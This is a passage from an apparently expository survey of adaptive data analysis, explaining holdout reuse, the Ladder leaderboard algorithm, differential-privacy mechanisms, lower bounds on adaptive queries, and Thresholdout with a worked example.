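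The saving is also in evaluations, and fewer evaluations do not always mean less data. All the candidate prompts can run on the same labelled items, so testing every prompt on every item requires more computing but no more labels. Each evaluation of the robot policies is a new episode, so fewer evaluations mean less data.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) extends the method to use fewer human labels. It combines a few human labels with many automatic ones and corrects for the automatic grader's bias. The list of candidates is given at the start, and the procedure adaptively chooses which candidate to test next and when to stop.

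*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how best to make that choice. Its method gives more data to hypotheses whose evidence is growing quickly or still uncertain, and stops sampling a hypothesis once it has been rejected. The method controls the false discovery rate, but the same e-processes would also work with a Bonferroni threshold.

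They also prove a limit on how many observations any such method can save. To find all the real effects reliably, a method must also take some observations for every true null, since it cannot otherwise rule out a real effect there. When all the effects are the same size, the total number of observations therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of hypotheses, however the method directs its sampling. A fixed list of statistical queries does not need this many observations because every data point helps to answer every query.

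## Can the union bound cover tests that have not been chosen yet?

Sample splitting, which uses fresh data for every adaptive test, took 530,000 data points for 1,000 adaptive queries. An approach that needs less data is to reuse one dataset but limit how much the analyst can learn from it. If the earlier answers can take at most N different values, they can lead the analyst to at most N different next tests. The union bound depends only on the number of tests, so it can cover these N without anyone knowing which they are.

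### Counting the possible tests

In the earlier example, an analyst compared a drug with a placebo in 20 groups and then pooled the groups in which the drug looked better. Correcting for 21 tests failed, but the analyst could only have chosen one of 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 pools, and the p-value for each pool is valid when that pool is fixed in advance. A cut-off of 0.05/1,048,575, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, therefore keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Reaching 80% power with this cut-off takes about 2.6 times as much data as it does when correcting for 21 fixed tests.

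Dwork and colleagues prove the general rule in their paper on holdout reuse. Suppose a first analysis of the dataset S gives an answer y with at most N possible values, and the analyst uses only y to choose the next test. For each y, let R(y) be the set of datasets on which the test chosen after y would give a false positive.

1. For any one value of y, the test is fixed. If every fixed test has an error probability of at most p, then P(S is in R(y)) ≤ p.
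2. If the test that the analyst actually runs gives a false positive, S must be in R(y) for the answer y that the analyst received. S is then in at least one of the N sets.
3. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of N terms, each no larger than p, so it is at most N·p.

This proof bounds the errors of all N tests that could have been chosen. Each of these tests is fixed, so the proof never has to bound the error of a test that the data helped to choose.

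The same proof works for any kind of mistake, such as an estimate that is off by more than τ. It also works if the analyst makes random choices or uses other data, because the bound holds for every possible combination of the two, and therefore on average.

When the choice of test depends on several earlier answers, the numbers of possible values multiply, so ten yes-or-no answers can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different tests. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of this number. At a tolerance of 0.1, each yes-or-no answer adds 50·ln 2, or about 35 data points, and an answer with ten possible values adds about 115.

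### Rounded answers

An exact average can have so many possible values that counting the possible next queries is useless, as in Smith's example of an answer that encodes the whole dataset. Rounding prevents this. Suppose the analyst receives each sample average rounded to the nearest of the 50 values 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. Rounding changes an answer by at most 0.01, so the answer is within 0.1 of the truth if the sample average is within 0.09. There is one possible first query and 50 possible second queries, one for each rounded answer to the first. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over these 51 queries, 471 data points are enough for both answers.

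For k queries, the number of possible queries is 1 + 50 + 50² + … + 50ᵏ⁻¹, which is less than 50ᵏ. If 2·50ᵏ·exp(−2ns²) is at most β, every sample average that the analyst could ask for is within s of its population value. Solving for s gives

s = √((k·ln 50 + ln(2/β))/(2n)).

The error is therefore of order √(k/n), apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of values. For 1,000 queries, the method needs about 241,000 data points, less than half as many as splitting the data.

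A more careful count could not improve this rate much, because the majority-vote attack still works when answers are rounded. Guessers who score just under and just over one half still get different answers, 0.49 and 0.51. With 9,900 data points, a vote of 1,000 guessers is still off by 0.1. The guarantee requires 24 times as many data points, but both sample sizes grow in proportion to k.

Hoeffding's inequality is the only step that uses the independence of the data points. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, use this to extend the method to correlated data. Suppose the error on a fixed query exceeds its usual margin with probability at most δ, and rounding is accurate to within r. They show that the probability that any of k adaptive answers is off by more than that margin plus r is at most k·δ·(1/r)ᵏ. The margin can differ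 from query to query, and the method does not need to know it.

Rounding the answers loses little that the analyst needs, since two digits are usually enough. But the amount of data required still grows in proportion to the number of queries. For it to grow only logarithmically, as it does with fixed tests, the answers must reveal far less about the data.

### Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass

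In the most favourable case, adaptivity requires no extra data. In a method that Nakkiran and Błasiok call the Generic Holdout, the analyst splits the data into an exploration set and a holdout, and uses the exploration set in any way to find a promising hypothesis. The analyst then tests it on the holdout and learns only whether it passed or failed. If it failed, the analyst can go back to the exploration set and try another hypothesis, up to k times, stopping at the first pass.

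Testing each hypothesis at level α/k keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α:

1. Take the exploration set and any random choices by the analyst as given. The first hypothesis, H₁, does not depend on the holdout.
2. If H₁ fails, the analyst proposes H₂. The only thing they have learned from the holdout is the word "fail", so they would propose the same H₂ for every holdout on which H₁ fails.
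3. In the same way, let Hᵢ be the hypothesis that the analyst would propose after i − 1 fails. The holdout has no influence on the list H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ.
4. The analyst stops at the first pass, so every test they run is on this list. A false positive requires a true null on the list to pass, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most k·α/k = α.

This is the ordinary Bonferroni correction for a fixed list, except that nobody has written the list down. With 1,000 hypotheses and α = 0.05, each test has a level of 0.00005. For statistical queries, 530 data points are enough to put the holdout average of every query on the list within 0.1 of its population value. Splitting the data would take 1,000 times as many. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of tests, k, beforehand, because the level of the i-th test can shrink like 1/i², as in alpha-spending, as long as the levels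 sum to at most α.

Nakkiran and Błasiok compare the Generic Holdout with a thought experiment. A scientist explores the data, thinks of a hypothesis, pretends it has failed, thinks of the next one, and continues until there are 1,000 to test at once. The statistics are the same, but few people could do this. They would have to predict how they would react to 999 failures, and develop all 1,000 hypotheses even if the third one was right. With the Generic Holdout, they do only the work that turns out to be necessary.

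The guarantee depends on hiding the scores and p-values. Suppose an analyst learns the exact scores of 1,000 random guessers on a holdout of 530 points. A majority vote built from those scores gets about 86% on the same holdout, although its true accuracy is 50%. If the analyst instead learns only whether each guesser scored above 60%, almost certainly none of the 1,000 passes, because a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The analyst then can't tell which guessers scored slightly above one half, so can't use that information to build the vote.

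A holdout also needs to let real effects pass, since one that failed every hypothesis would prevent false positives too. If one hypothesis on the list is a real effect that its test detects 80% of the time, at least one hypothesis passes at least 80% of the time. The first to pass is a false positive at most 5% of the time, so the analyst ends with a real effect at least 75% of the time.

Hiding the scores does the most harm when a good idea narrowly fails. Suppose the analyst wants classifiers with a true error rate below 50%, and a classifier passes if its measured error rate on 530 points is below 40%. A classifier with a true error rate of 42% would be a real discovery, but it passes only about 18% of the time. The other 82% of the time, the analyst sees only a failure, just as for a worthless classifier, and may abandon an idea that needed only a small improvement.

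An analyst who also wants to know how strong a confirmed effect is can keep a further holdout, as Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest. For statistical queries, the analyst can also look at the passing hypothesis's score on the first holdout, provided that nobody uses that holdout again. The guarantee already puts the score within 0.1 of the true value, and there are no later tests for it to influence.

The method works equally well with the answers reversed. Nakkiran and Błasiok imagine that journals keep part of a large public dataset, such as one from a genome-wide study, in a vault. After a paper passes normal review, the journals check it once against the vault. If nearly all such papers are right, "pass" is the uninformative answer, and the journals can keep using the vault until a paper fails.

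### Several informative answers

Most analysts want to continue after the first surprise, and Dwork and colleagues designed SparseValidate to let them. The analyst submits yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model's score there is much lower than its score on the training data. The answer is usually "no", and a "yes" means that the model has overfitted. The analyst can use the holdout until they have asked k questions or received B "yes" answers, whichever comes first.

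A transcript is now a string of at most k answers, of which at most B are "yes". The positions of the "yes" answers determine the whole string, so there are at most about kᴮ possible transcripts. With k = 1,000 and B = 1, for example, the single "yes" can come at any of 1,000 positions or not at all, which makes 1,001 transcripts. Each of the k steps therefore has at most about kᴮ possible queries, which makes about kᴮ⁺¹ at most across all steps. For statistical queries, the holdout needs 50·ln(40·kᴮ⁺¹) data points to keep all their averages within 0.1 of their true values.

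This count gives 876 points for B = 1, whereas the Generic Holdout needs 530. The difference comes from queries that the analyst thinks of after the last informative answer. Dwork and colleagues count them, which is useful if somebody will later score a final model on the same holdout. Otherwise, the number of possible queries falls to the number of ways to choose at least 1 and at most B of the k positions.

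| Informative answers, B | Data points, including queries after the holdout closes | Data points if nobody uses the holdout after it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 876 | 530 |
| 2 | 1,221 | 841 |
| 5 | 2,257 | 1,672 |
| 10 | 3,984 | 2,882 |

The analyst could instead move to a fresh part of the data after each informative answer. For B = 5, that would take about 3,055 points.

Even with no limit on the number of informative answers, 1,000 yes-or-no answers lead to fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible queries. Covering them all requires about 35,000 points, a fifteenth of what splitting requires. Most of the saving therefore comes from one-bit answers. Limiting the number of informative answers to B reduces the requirement by another factor of ten or more when such answers are rare.

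SparseValidate accepts almost any question about the data, as long as each question, if fixed in advance, would rarely get a false "yes". An analyst could fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data, use the same program to fit another to the holdout, and ask whether the two sets of parameters differ by more than some margin. Or the analyst could ask whether a variable-selection method picks mostly the same variables on both datasets.

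The method does not tell the analyst how badly a model has overfitted. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding a rounded score to each informative answer. With ten possible scores, this requires about 115 more data points per informative answer. They think a separate dataset for such corrections will often be more economical. Thresholdout, their main algorithm for a reusable holdout, returns a noisy correction instead.

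The analyst also has to use the informative answers carefully, because someone whose models usually overfit would use up five "yes" answers almost at once and then need a new holdout. Nakkiran and Błasiok expect most exploratory hypotheses to be wrong, so they prefer to limit the number of passes when researchers are exploring. Guess and Check, a later method from Rogers and colleagues, also counts transcripts.

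### The Ladder

In a machine-learning competition, participants want scores as well as verdicts. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, gives a participant a new score only when a submission clearly beats that participant's previous best. Here a score is an error rate, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a step size η:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the holdout.
2. If it is more than η below the last published score, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
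3. Otherwise, publish the last score again.

Each new score is at least η below the last one, so the published score can change only about 1/η times. A transcript is determined by when each change happened and what the new score was. Each change has at most k possible times and about 1/η possible scores, so there are roughly (k/η)^(1/η) possible transcripts. With k = 1,000 submissions and η = 0.1, that is about 10⁴⁰. If the leaderboard published every score, rounded to one of ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

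The published score has two sources of error. The step size contributes up to η, and sampling contributes about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), by the union bound over all the transcripts. A smaller step reduces the first error but increases the second, because it allows more changes. The best step size makes the two about equal, and *The Ladder* proves a total error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, whereas an ordinary leaderboard can be off by √(k/n). However, the error shrinks more slowly as the holdout grows, and halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a fixed list. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can have an error below the order of √(log k/n), even for fixed submissions, and they leave the gap between the two rates open.

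*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* simplifies the algorithm by publishing each participant's best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η. It suggests about 1,000 data points for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01, but these figures omit constants and logarithms. When they are included, the paper's theorem requires about 25,000 points for 1,000 submissions and about 47,000 for a million submissions, at a precision of 0.1 and β = 0.05.

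The Ladder guarantees less than the other methods in this section. It guarantees only that the published score is close to the true error rate of the participant's best submission so far. The guarantee also assumes one account per participant. With M accounts, the error bound grows by a factor of M^(1/3), and someone who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt instead run one copy of the algorithm for each rank on the leaderboard, which works however many accounts people have.

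Since the best step size is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. This version publishes a score when the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tested it in a simulation of the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard's score became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of k random submissions.

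A different attack defeats this automatic version, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*. The attacker submits a list of labels that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. If a swap corrects two labels, the error rate falls by 2/n. This exceeds the standard error of the difference, which is about √2/n, so the leaderboard publishes the new score and the attacker learns both labels. The version with a fixed step would ignore such a small change. Blum and Hardt describe the significance test as mainly heuristic, and their theorem does not cover it.

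Blum and Hardt also ran the automatic version of the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, which had 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test items, and the private one, which decided the final ranking, used 8,400. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Among the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped on the private leaderboard, and the entries in fifth to seventh place changed order on the public one. These changes were too small to matter. When Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry with each of the next nine on the private data, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after a Bonferroni correction.

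This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a normal competition. The competition had hardly any overfitting to prevent, so the test doesn't show whether the Ladder prevents it. The participants had also been responding to Kaggle's scores, so the test can't show how they would have worked with less feedback.

Less feedback could be a serious handicap for participants in a field that advances by small steps. A participant sees the same unchanged score whether their new model does slightly better than the old one, does slightly worse, or fails completely. On SWE-bench Verified, a Ladder with a step of one percentage point would have held back more than half of the increases in the top score during 2025 until the unpublished gains added up to more than one point.

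## How does adding noise to the answers protect reused data?

Rounding an answer limits how much it reveals, but the amount of data required still grows in proportion to the number of queries. Adding random noise to each answer can slow this growth, so that the data required is proportional to the square root of the number of queries. The noise has to be large enough to mask chance patterns in the sample but small enough to leave the answers useful.

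Adding noise reduces the overfitting in the majority vote of 500 random guessers, which scored 57% on 10,000 data points although its true accuracy was 50%. Each guesser's measured accuracy typically differs from 50% by only half a percentage point. If normal noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points is added to each score, the noise largely determines which guessers the analyst reverses. Only 58% of these decisions match the ones based on exact scores, compared with 50% for coin tosses, and the vote's accuracy on the sample falls to about 51.7%.

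More noise reduces the overfitting further but makes every answer less accurate. When the standard deviation of the noise, σ, is well above 1/(2√n), the vote's accuracy on the sample is too high by about 0.16·√k/(nσ). The noise also adds an error of about σ to each answer. The two errors are of the same order when σ is about k^(1/4)/√n.

This calculation covers only one attack. A guarantee has to hold however the analyst chooses the queries, and differential privacy makes that possible.

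### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. According to *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026), it has since become the gold standard for analysing data with rigorous privacy guarantees. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one data point and any set E of possible outputs,

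P(M(S) is in E) ≤ e^ε·P(M(S′) is in E) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, an outcome with a 20% probability on one dataset has at most a 22.1% probability on the other. The inequality therefore limits how much anyone can learn about a single data point from the output. Exact averages violate it, because changing one data point can reduce the probability of an output from 100% to 0%.

Differential privacy has two properties that make it suitable for adaptive analysis. The first is post-processing, which means that anything someone calculates from the output, without going back to the data, is just as private as the output. This includes the analyst's choice of the next query. Smith explains that the definition limits changes in probabilities instead of changes in the answers because, if one data point changed an answer even slightly, an analyst could react by asking a completely different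 query. Under differential privacy, changing one data point barely changes the probability of each possible reaction.

The second property is adaptive composition, which limits the total privacy loss from a series of private answers. If ε is small and each of k answers is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the k answers together are roughly (ε√k, kδ)-differentially private, even if each query depends on the earlier answers.

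### The Gaussian mechanism

Computer scientists call a procedure that holds the data and answers queries a mechanism. The Gaussian mechanism works as follows:

1. The analyst, who has no direct access to the data, submits a function φ with values between 0 and 1.
2. The mechanism calculates the average of φ over the n data points.
3. It draws a new random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to the average.
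4. The analyst receives the sum and uses it, along with all earlier answers, to choose the next function.

The mechanism also shows why giving k answers loses about √k times as much privacy as giving one. Take two datasets that differ in one data point, and compare how likely a given transcript is under each. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, and it has to stay below ε except with a probability of about δ.

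Changing one data point moves a sample average by at most 1/n. The loss from one answer is therefore a normal random variable with a mean of at most 1/(2n²σ²) and a standard deviation of at most 1/(nσ). With 100,000 data points and σ = 0.01, the standard deviation is at most 0.001. Over 1,000 answers, the total loss has a mean of at most 0.0005 and a standard deviation of at most √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. The losses partly cancel because the noise is independent, so some answers are more likely under one dataset and some under the other. If all 1,000 were more likely under the same dataset, their losses could add up to about 1.

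Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, use a precise version of this result. With ρ = k/(2n²σ²), the Gaussian mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private for

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(√(πρ)/δ)).

When ρ is small, the second term dominates, so ε is of order √k/(nσ), apart from a logarithmic factor.

### From the sample to the population

By the transfer theorem, a private mechanism whose answers are accurate on the sample also gives accurate answers for the population. Privacy alone is not enough, because a mechanism that answers 0.5 to every query is perfectly private and useless. Accuracy on the sample is not enough either, because exact sample averages still allow overfitting.

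Suppose a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and all its answers are within s of the sample averages except with probability b. Then for any positive c and d, all its answers are within

s + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population averages, except with probability b/c + δ/d. Jung and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment:

1. The analysis ends, leaving a transcript of queries and answers. Many datasets could have produced this transcript, some more probably than others. Their probabilities, given the transcript, form the posterior distribution.
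2. Imagine discarding the real dataset and drawing a replacement from the posterior distribution. The replacement and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the real dataset and the transcript. The answers are therefore just as likely to be close to the replacement's averages.
3. The answers were already fixed when the replacement was drawn. They can be reliably close to its averages only if they are close to the posterior mean, which is the average of φ over all the datasets that could have been drawn. By Markov's inequality, every answer is within s + c of its posterior mean, except with probability b/c.
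4. Differential privacy keeps the posterior mean close to the population average. If δ is zero, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the transcript multiplies the probability of any value of a data point by at most e^ε. Since φ is between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most e^ε − 1. A positive δ adds 2d to this limit and allows it to fail with probability δ/d.
5. Adding the distances in steps 3 and 4 gives the theorem.

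Step 4 fails in Smith's example, where an answer encodes the whole dataset. The answer is exactly right for the sample, so steps 2 and 3 hold, but only one dataset could have produced it. The posterior mean is therefore the sample average, which can be far from the population average.

Earlier proofs bounded the gap between sample and population averages directly. The best of them used a hypothetical "monitor" that reviews the whole interaction and selects the query with the largest gap. Jung and colleagues obtain the same rate with much smaller constants, which matters because the earlier guarantees improved on sample splitting only for enormous datasets.

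### From n queries to n²

For the Gaussian mechanism, the distance s comes from the noise. The largest of k noise values is about σ√(2·ln(k/b)). Ignoring logarithms, s is therefore of order σ, and the privacy term is of order √k/(nσ). The total error is smallest when σ is about k^(1/4)/√n, the same balance as in the majority-vote example, and it is then also of order k^(1/4)/√n.

Answering k queries to within τ therefore takes about √k/τ² data points, whereas exact averages and sample splitting both need at least k/τ². At a fixed tolerance, the number of queries the mechanism can answer grows like n² instead of n, so twice as much data allows four times as many queries. But the constants are large. For 1,000 queries with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the formula of Jung and colleagues gives about 270,000 data points, which is about half as many as splitting needs but slightly more than the 241,000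 for rounding.

Noise is also a poor choice when the analysis has few rounds. Smith describes a mechanism with an error of order √(r·log k/n) for r rounds of adaptivity, which works even without information about where each round ends. Ignoring constants, the Gaussian mechanism would do better on a million queries only if the analysis had more than about 70 rounds. Liu and colleagues point out that an analyst who knows the number of rounds can calculate a limit on the error in advance.

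### Corrected thresholds for p-values

The transfer theorem applies to averages, which hardly change when one data point does. P-values can change much more. For the coin that landed heads 61 times in 100, changing one head to a tail raises the p-value from 0.035 to 0.057.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, correct p-values with a measure of how much an output reveals about the dataset. The max-information is at most m bits if seeing the output never multiplies the probability of any dataset by more than 2^m. An approximate version allows an additional error probability β. If an analyst uses such an output to choose a test, the test has a false positive rate of at most α when its cut-off is

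(α − β)/2^m.

If the analyst had chosen the test using an independent dataset, the probability of a false positive would be at most (α − β)/2^m. Using the same dataset can multiply this probability by at most 2^m and add at most β, so the probability is still at most α.

The Bonferroni cut-off α/k and the cut-off α/N for a test chosen using an output with N possible values have the same form. Smith shows that α/N is also an information bound, with m equal to log₂N. In this sense, 2^m is the effective number of tests. Adding noise can keep this number small even when the output has infinitely many possible values.

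For a procedure with δ = 0 and independent data points, an earlier theorem by Dwork and colleagues limits 2^m to

exp(ε²n/2 + ε√(n·ln(2/β)/2)).

With 10,000 data points, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the analyst can receive one sample average with added noise that has an average size of one percentage point. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The limit on 2^m is 8.4, so with α = 0.05 the next test has a cut-off of 0.04/8.4, or about 0.0048. This is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for ten or eleven tests. Rounding the average to one of 50 values instead would change it by at most one point, but the cut-off would be stricter, at 0.05/50 = 0.001.

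After ten answers, the comparison reverses, and rounding gives the smaller limit on 2^m. If δ must be zero, ε grows in proportion to the number of answers, so it reaches 0.1 and the limit for noisy answers is about e^66. Ten rounded answers have only 50¹⁰ possible values, or about e^39. Rogers and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to procedures with a small positive δ, whose total ε grows only like √k for k answers. When δ is small enough, the max-information of these procedures is of order ε²n, so it grows in proportion to k instead of k², and an analyst can run quadratically more adaptive tests with the same correction.

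The extension requires a procedure with a positive δ to come before any other analysis of the data. This is because it assumes that the data points are independent, and they may no longer be once the analyst has seen some other output. Rogers and colleagues construct a case in which a short output followed by a differentially private one reveals the entire dataset, although each is harmless alone.

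Max-information limits the worst case. For ordinary mutual information, which is an average, Smith gives a much weaker guarantee. If an output carries one bit of mutual information, keeping the false positive rate at 5% requires a cut-off of about 10⁻¹², compared with 0.025 for one bit of max-information.

### The ceiling at n² queries

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient mechanism can reliably answer more than about n³ adaptive queries, where n is the number of data points. A mechanism is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with n and the number of attributes of each data point. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* to about n², which the Gaussian mechanism already reaches. Both results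 assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

In the proofs, an analyst uses a fingerprinting code to work out which data points are in the sample. Such a code is a way of watermarking copies of a film so that the owner can trace a pirated copy even if several buyers combined their copies to make it. In the attack, the data points correspond to the buyers and the mechanism's answers to the pirated copy. If the answers are accurate, the code identifies a data point in the sample. The analyst excludes that point from later queries and repeats the process until almost none of the sample is left to support accurate answers.

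A mechanism might avoid this by using the query's values on points outside its sample. The analyst therefore encrypts each value with a key that is part of the corresponding data point, so the mechanism can read only the values on its own sample. The proofs need one-way functions for this encryption. Hardt and Ullman's attack uses about n² queries to find each data point, while Steinke and Ullman's finds the whole sample with about n² queries in total.

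The attack requires data with many attributes. If there are far more data points than possible records, the sample closely matches the population and every average is accurate. But when each of the n records has about n² yes-or-no attributes, Steinke and Ullman prove that even unlimited computing power does not raise the limit on how many questions can be answered accurately. Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as a realistic example, since they may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

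Between these extremes, slow mechanisms can answer exponentially many queries. They keep an estimate of the probability of every possible record and revise it when it gives a wrong answer. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues put the number at about exp(n/√(log D)), where D is the number of possible records, in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026). They credit Lyu and Talwar's *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) with showing that this cannot be improved.

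The n² ceiling applies at a fixed tolerance. How the data requirement depends on the tolerance remained open until November 2026. For k queries at tolerance τ, the Gaussian mechanism needs about √k/τ² data points, but the known lower bounds were only about √k/τ + 1/τ². Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues found a mechanism that needs only the smaller amount, apart from logarithmic factors, and verified their results in the proof checker Lean (*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, 2026). For a million queries and τ = 0.01, √k/τ² is 10 million and √k/τ + 1/τ² is 110,000. The omitted factors could be large, so these are not practical sample sizes.

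The improvement comes from no longer requiring the answers to match the sample averages. In the transfer theorem, the error includes e^ε − 1, so the Gaussian mechanism has to keep ε as small as τ. Gribelyuk and colleagues allow a much larger ε. The analyst's queries may then overfit the ordinary sample averages, but they prove that some nearly equal weighting of the same data points gives accurate averages for all the queries.

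The mechanism isn't given these weights, so it has to search for them. It divides the data into blocks and compares the blocks' predictions for each query. When two neighbouring blocks give different predictions, it adjusts their weights to bring the predictions closer together. The number of adjustments is provably limited, so they reveal little about the data. At a fixed tolerance, the number of queries it can answer still grows like n², as the lower bounds require.

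### Mechanisms without randomness

Cohen and colleagues prove that any deterministic mechanism, meaning one that uses no random numbers of its own, can fail after about n·log n queries if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Because the mechanism is deterministic, the analyst can calculate how it would respond for every possible dataset and rule out those that do not fit its actual answers.

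The proof is simplest for a mechanism that uses only a query's values on its own sample. Suppose the population is a list of 20n equally likely points. The analyst considers queries that are 1 on the first j points and 0 on the rest. As j increases from 0 to 20n, an accurate answer has to rise from about 0 to about 1. Adding one point to the query can change the answer only for datasets that contain that point. So for some j, many datasets would give a low answer and many would give a high one. Whatever the mechanism answers, the analyst can rule out at least a tenth of the remaining datasets.

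The analyst excludes points that appear in most of the remaining datasets, then repeats the process. The analyst starts with (20n)ⁿ possible datasets, so for n = 1,000 data points, about 94,000 queries are enough to identify the sample or force a wrong answer.

The paper's July 2026 version extended this to mechanisms that examine the whole query, but only under special assumptions or for enormous sets of possible records. The November version removes those restrictions and, according to a footnote, the new proof was obtained using ChatGPT. The November version also covers mechanisms with limited randomness. With b random bits, a mechanism can fail after about n·log n + b queries, so reaching n² queries requires about n² random bits.

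Rounding is deterministic, and at a fixed tolerance it can answer a number of queries proportional to n. No deterministic method can do much better in the worst case. This bound matters less in practice because real analysts have limited computing power. Cohen and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a deterministic mechanism can answer about n² queries from such an analyst. The mechanism extracts a few random bits from the data and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch them into enough noise.

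### When the data are correlated or partly known

All the n² guarantees assume that the data points are independent. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) drop this assumption in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*. They allow only "concentrated" queries, whose sample averages would almost certainly be close to the true values if the queries were fixed in advance. When the queries are adaptive, however, adding noise works for only about n of them, even if each is as concentrated as it would be with independent data. Rapoport and colleagues prove that no mechanism that only adds independent noise to the sample averages can do much better.

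The counterexample is a dataset in which each distinct record appears many times. With n data points, there might be √n distinct records, each repeated √n times. Each query concerns only one small group of possible records, so its average cannot vary much, but the answer still reveals a lot about which record from that group is in the sample. The result is consistent with the n² ceiling if one counts only distinct records, since (√n)² = n. Correlation can therefore harm an adaptive analysis more than the accuracy of each separate average would suggest.

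An efficient mechanism can answer more queries if it has some knowledge of the population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that the mechanism can draw samples from a known reference distribution, and that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely in the real population as in the reference distribution. Under these assumptions, the amount of data an efficient mechanism needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it does for a fixed list.

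For example, a researcher running a simulation may know how the inputs arise but not which of two labels each input has. The reference distribution pairs each input with a label chosen by a coin toss. Every correctly labelled input is then at most twice as likely in the real population as in the reference distribution, so λ is 1/2. The encryption attack fails here because it requires a population concentrated on secret keys, which would be extremely rare in any reference distribution the mechanism could know.

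Huh's mechanism, which does not rely on differential privacy, answers queries from an approximate model of the population that starts as the reference distribution. It checks each answer against the sample and revises the model only when the model's answer and the sample's differ by more than a set amount. It makes at most on the order of 1/(λτ²) revisions, however many queries the analyst asks. A short record of the timing and direction of the revisions is enough to reconstruct every query, so the proof can use Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over all such records, as in the analysis of the Ladder.

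This method needs much more data when the analyst wants more precise answers, because the main term in its data requirement is proportional to log(k/τ)/(λτ⁴). Halving the tolerance τ therefore takes at least 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a fixed list. The method also requires a suitable reference distribution, which researchers may have for a simulation or a designed experiment but seldom have for medical records or text from the internet.

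## How does the reusable holdout work?

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise to every answer, and every answer weakens the privacy guarantee, even when it only confirms what the analyst expected. The reusable holdout avoids most of this privacy loss. The analyst explores a training set without restrictions but can access a second dataset, the holdout, only through an algorithm. Thresholdout, the main algorithm of this kind, returns a new number from the holdout only when the training set is misleading.

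### Thresholdout step by step

Whoever sets up Thresholdout chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. All the noise comes from Laplace distributions. The procedure, as Dwork and colleagues define it, is:

1. Before the first query, add noise of average size 2σ to T. Keep this noisy threshold for the queries that follow.
2. For each query, calculate the average on the training set and the average on the holdout.
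3. Add fresh noise of average size 4σ to the noisy threshold, and compare the result with the gap between the two averages.
4. If the gap is no larger, reply with the training average. The budget stays the same.
5. If the gap is larger, reply with the holdout average plus noise of average size σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

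The paper's introduction mistakenly describes the reply in step 5 as a noisy training average. The algorithm and its proof use the holdout average.

As an invented example, suppose T = 0.04, σ = 0.002 and B = 2, and an analyst asks for the accuracy of three classifiers.

| Classifier | Training average | Holdout average | Gap | Threshold after noise | Reply | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
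| Simple model | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Model with 300 extra features | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.048 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Model with ten extra features | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.74 | 1 |

The analyst sees only the training averages and the replies. For the simple model, the reply repeats the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees with it. The analyst also learns that the model with 300 extra features has overfitted and that its accuracy is about 72%. The reply for the last model is two points above its holdout average, a gap too small to trigger a correction.

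### What the theorem guarantees

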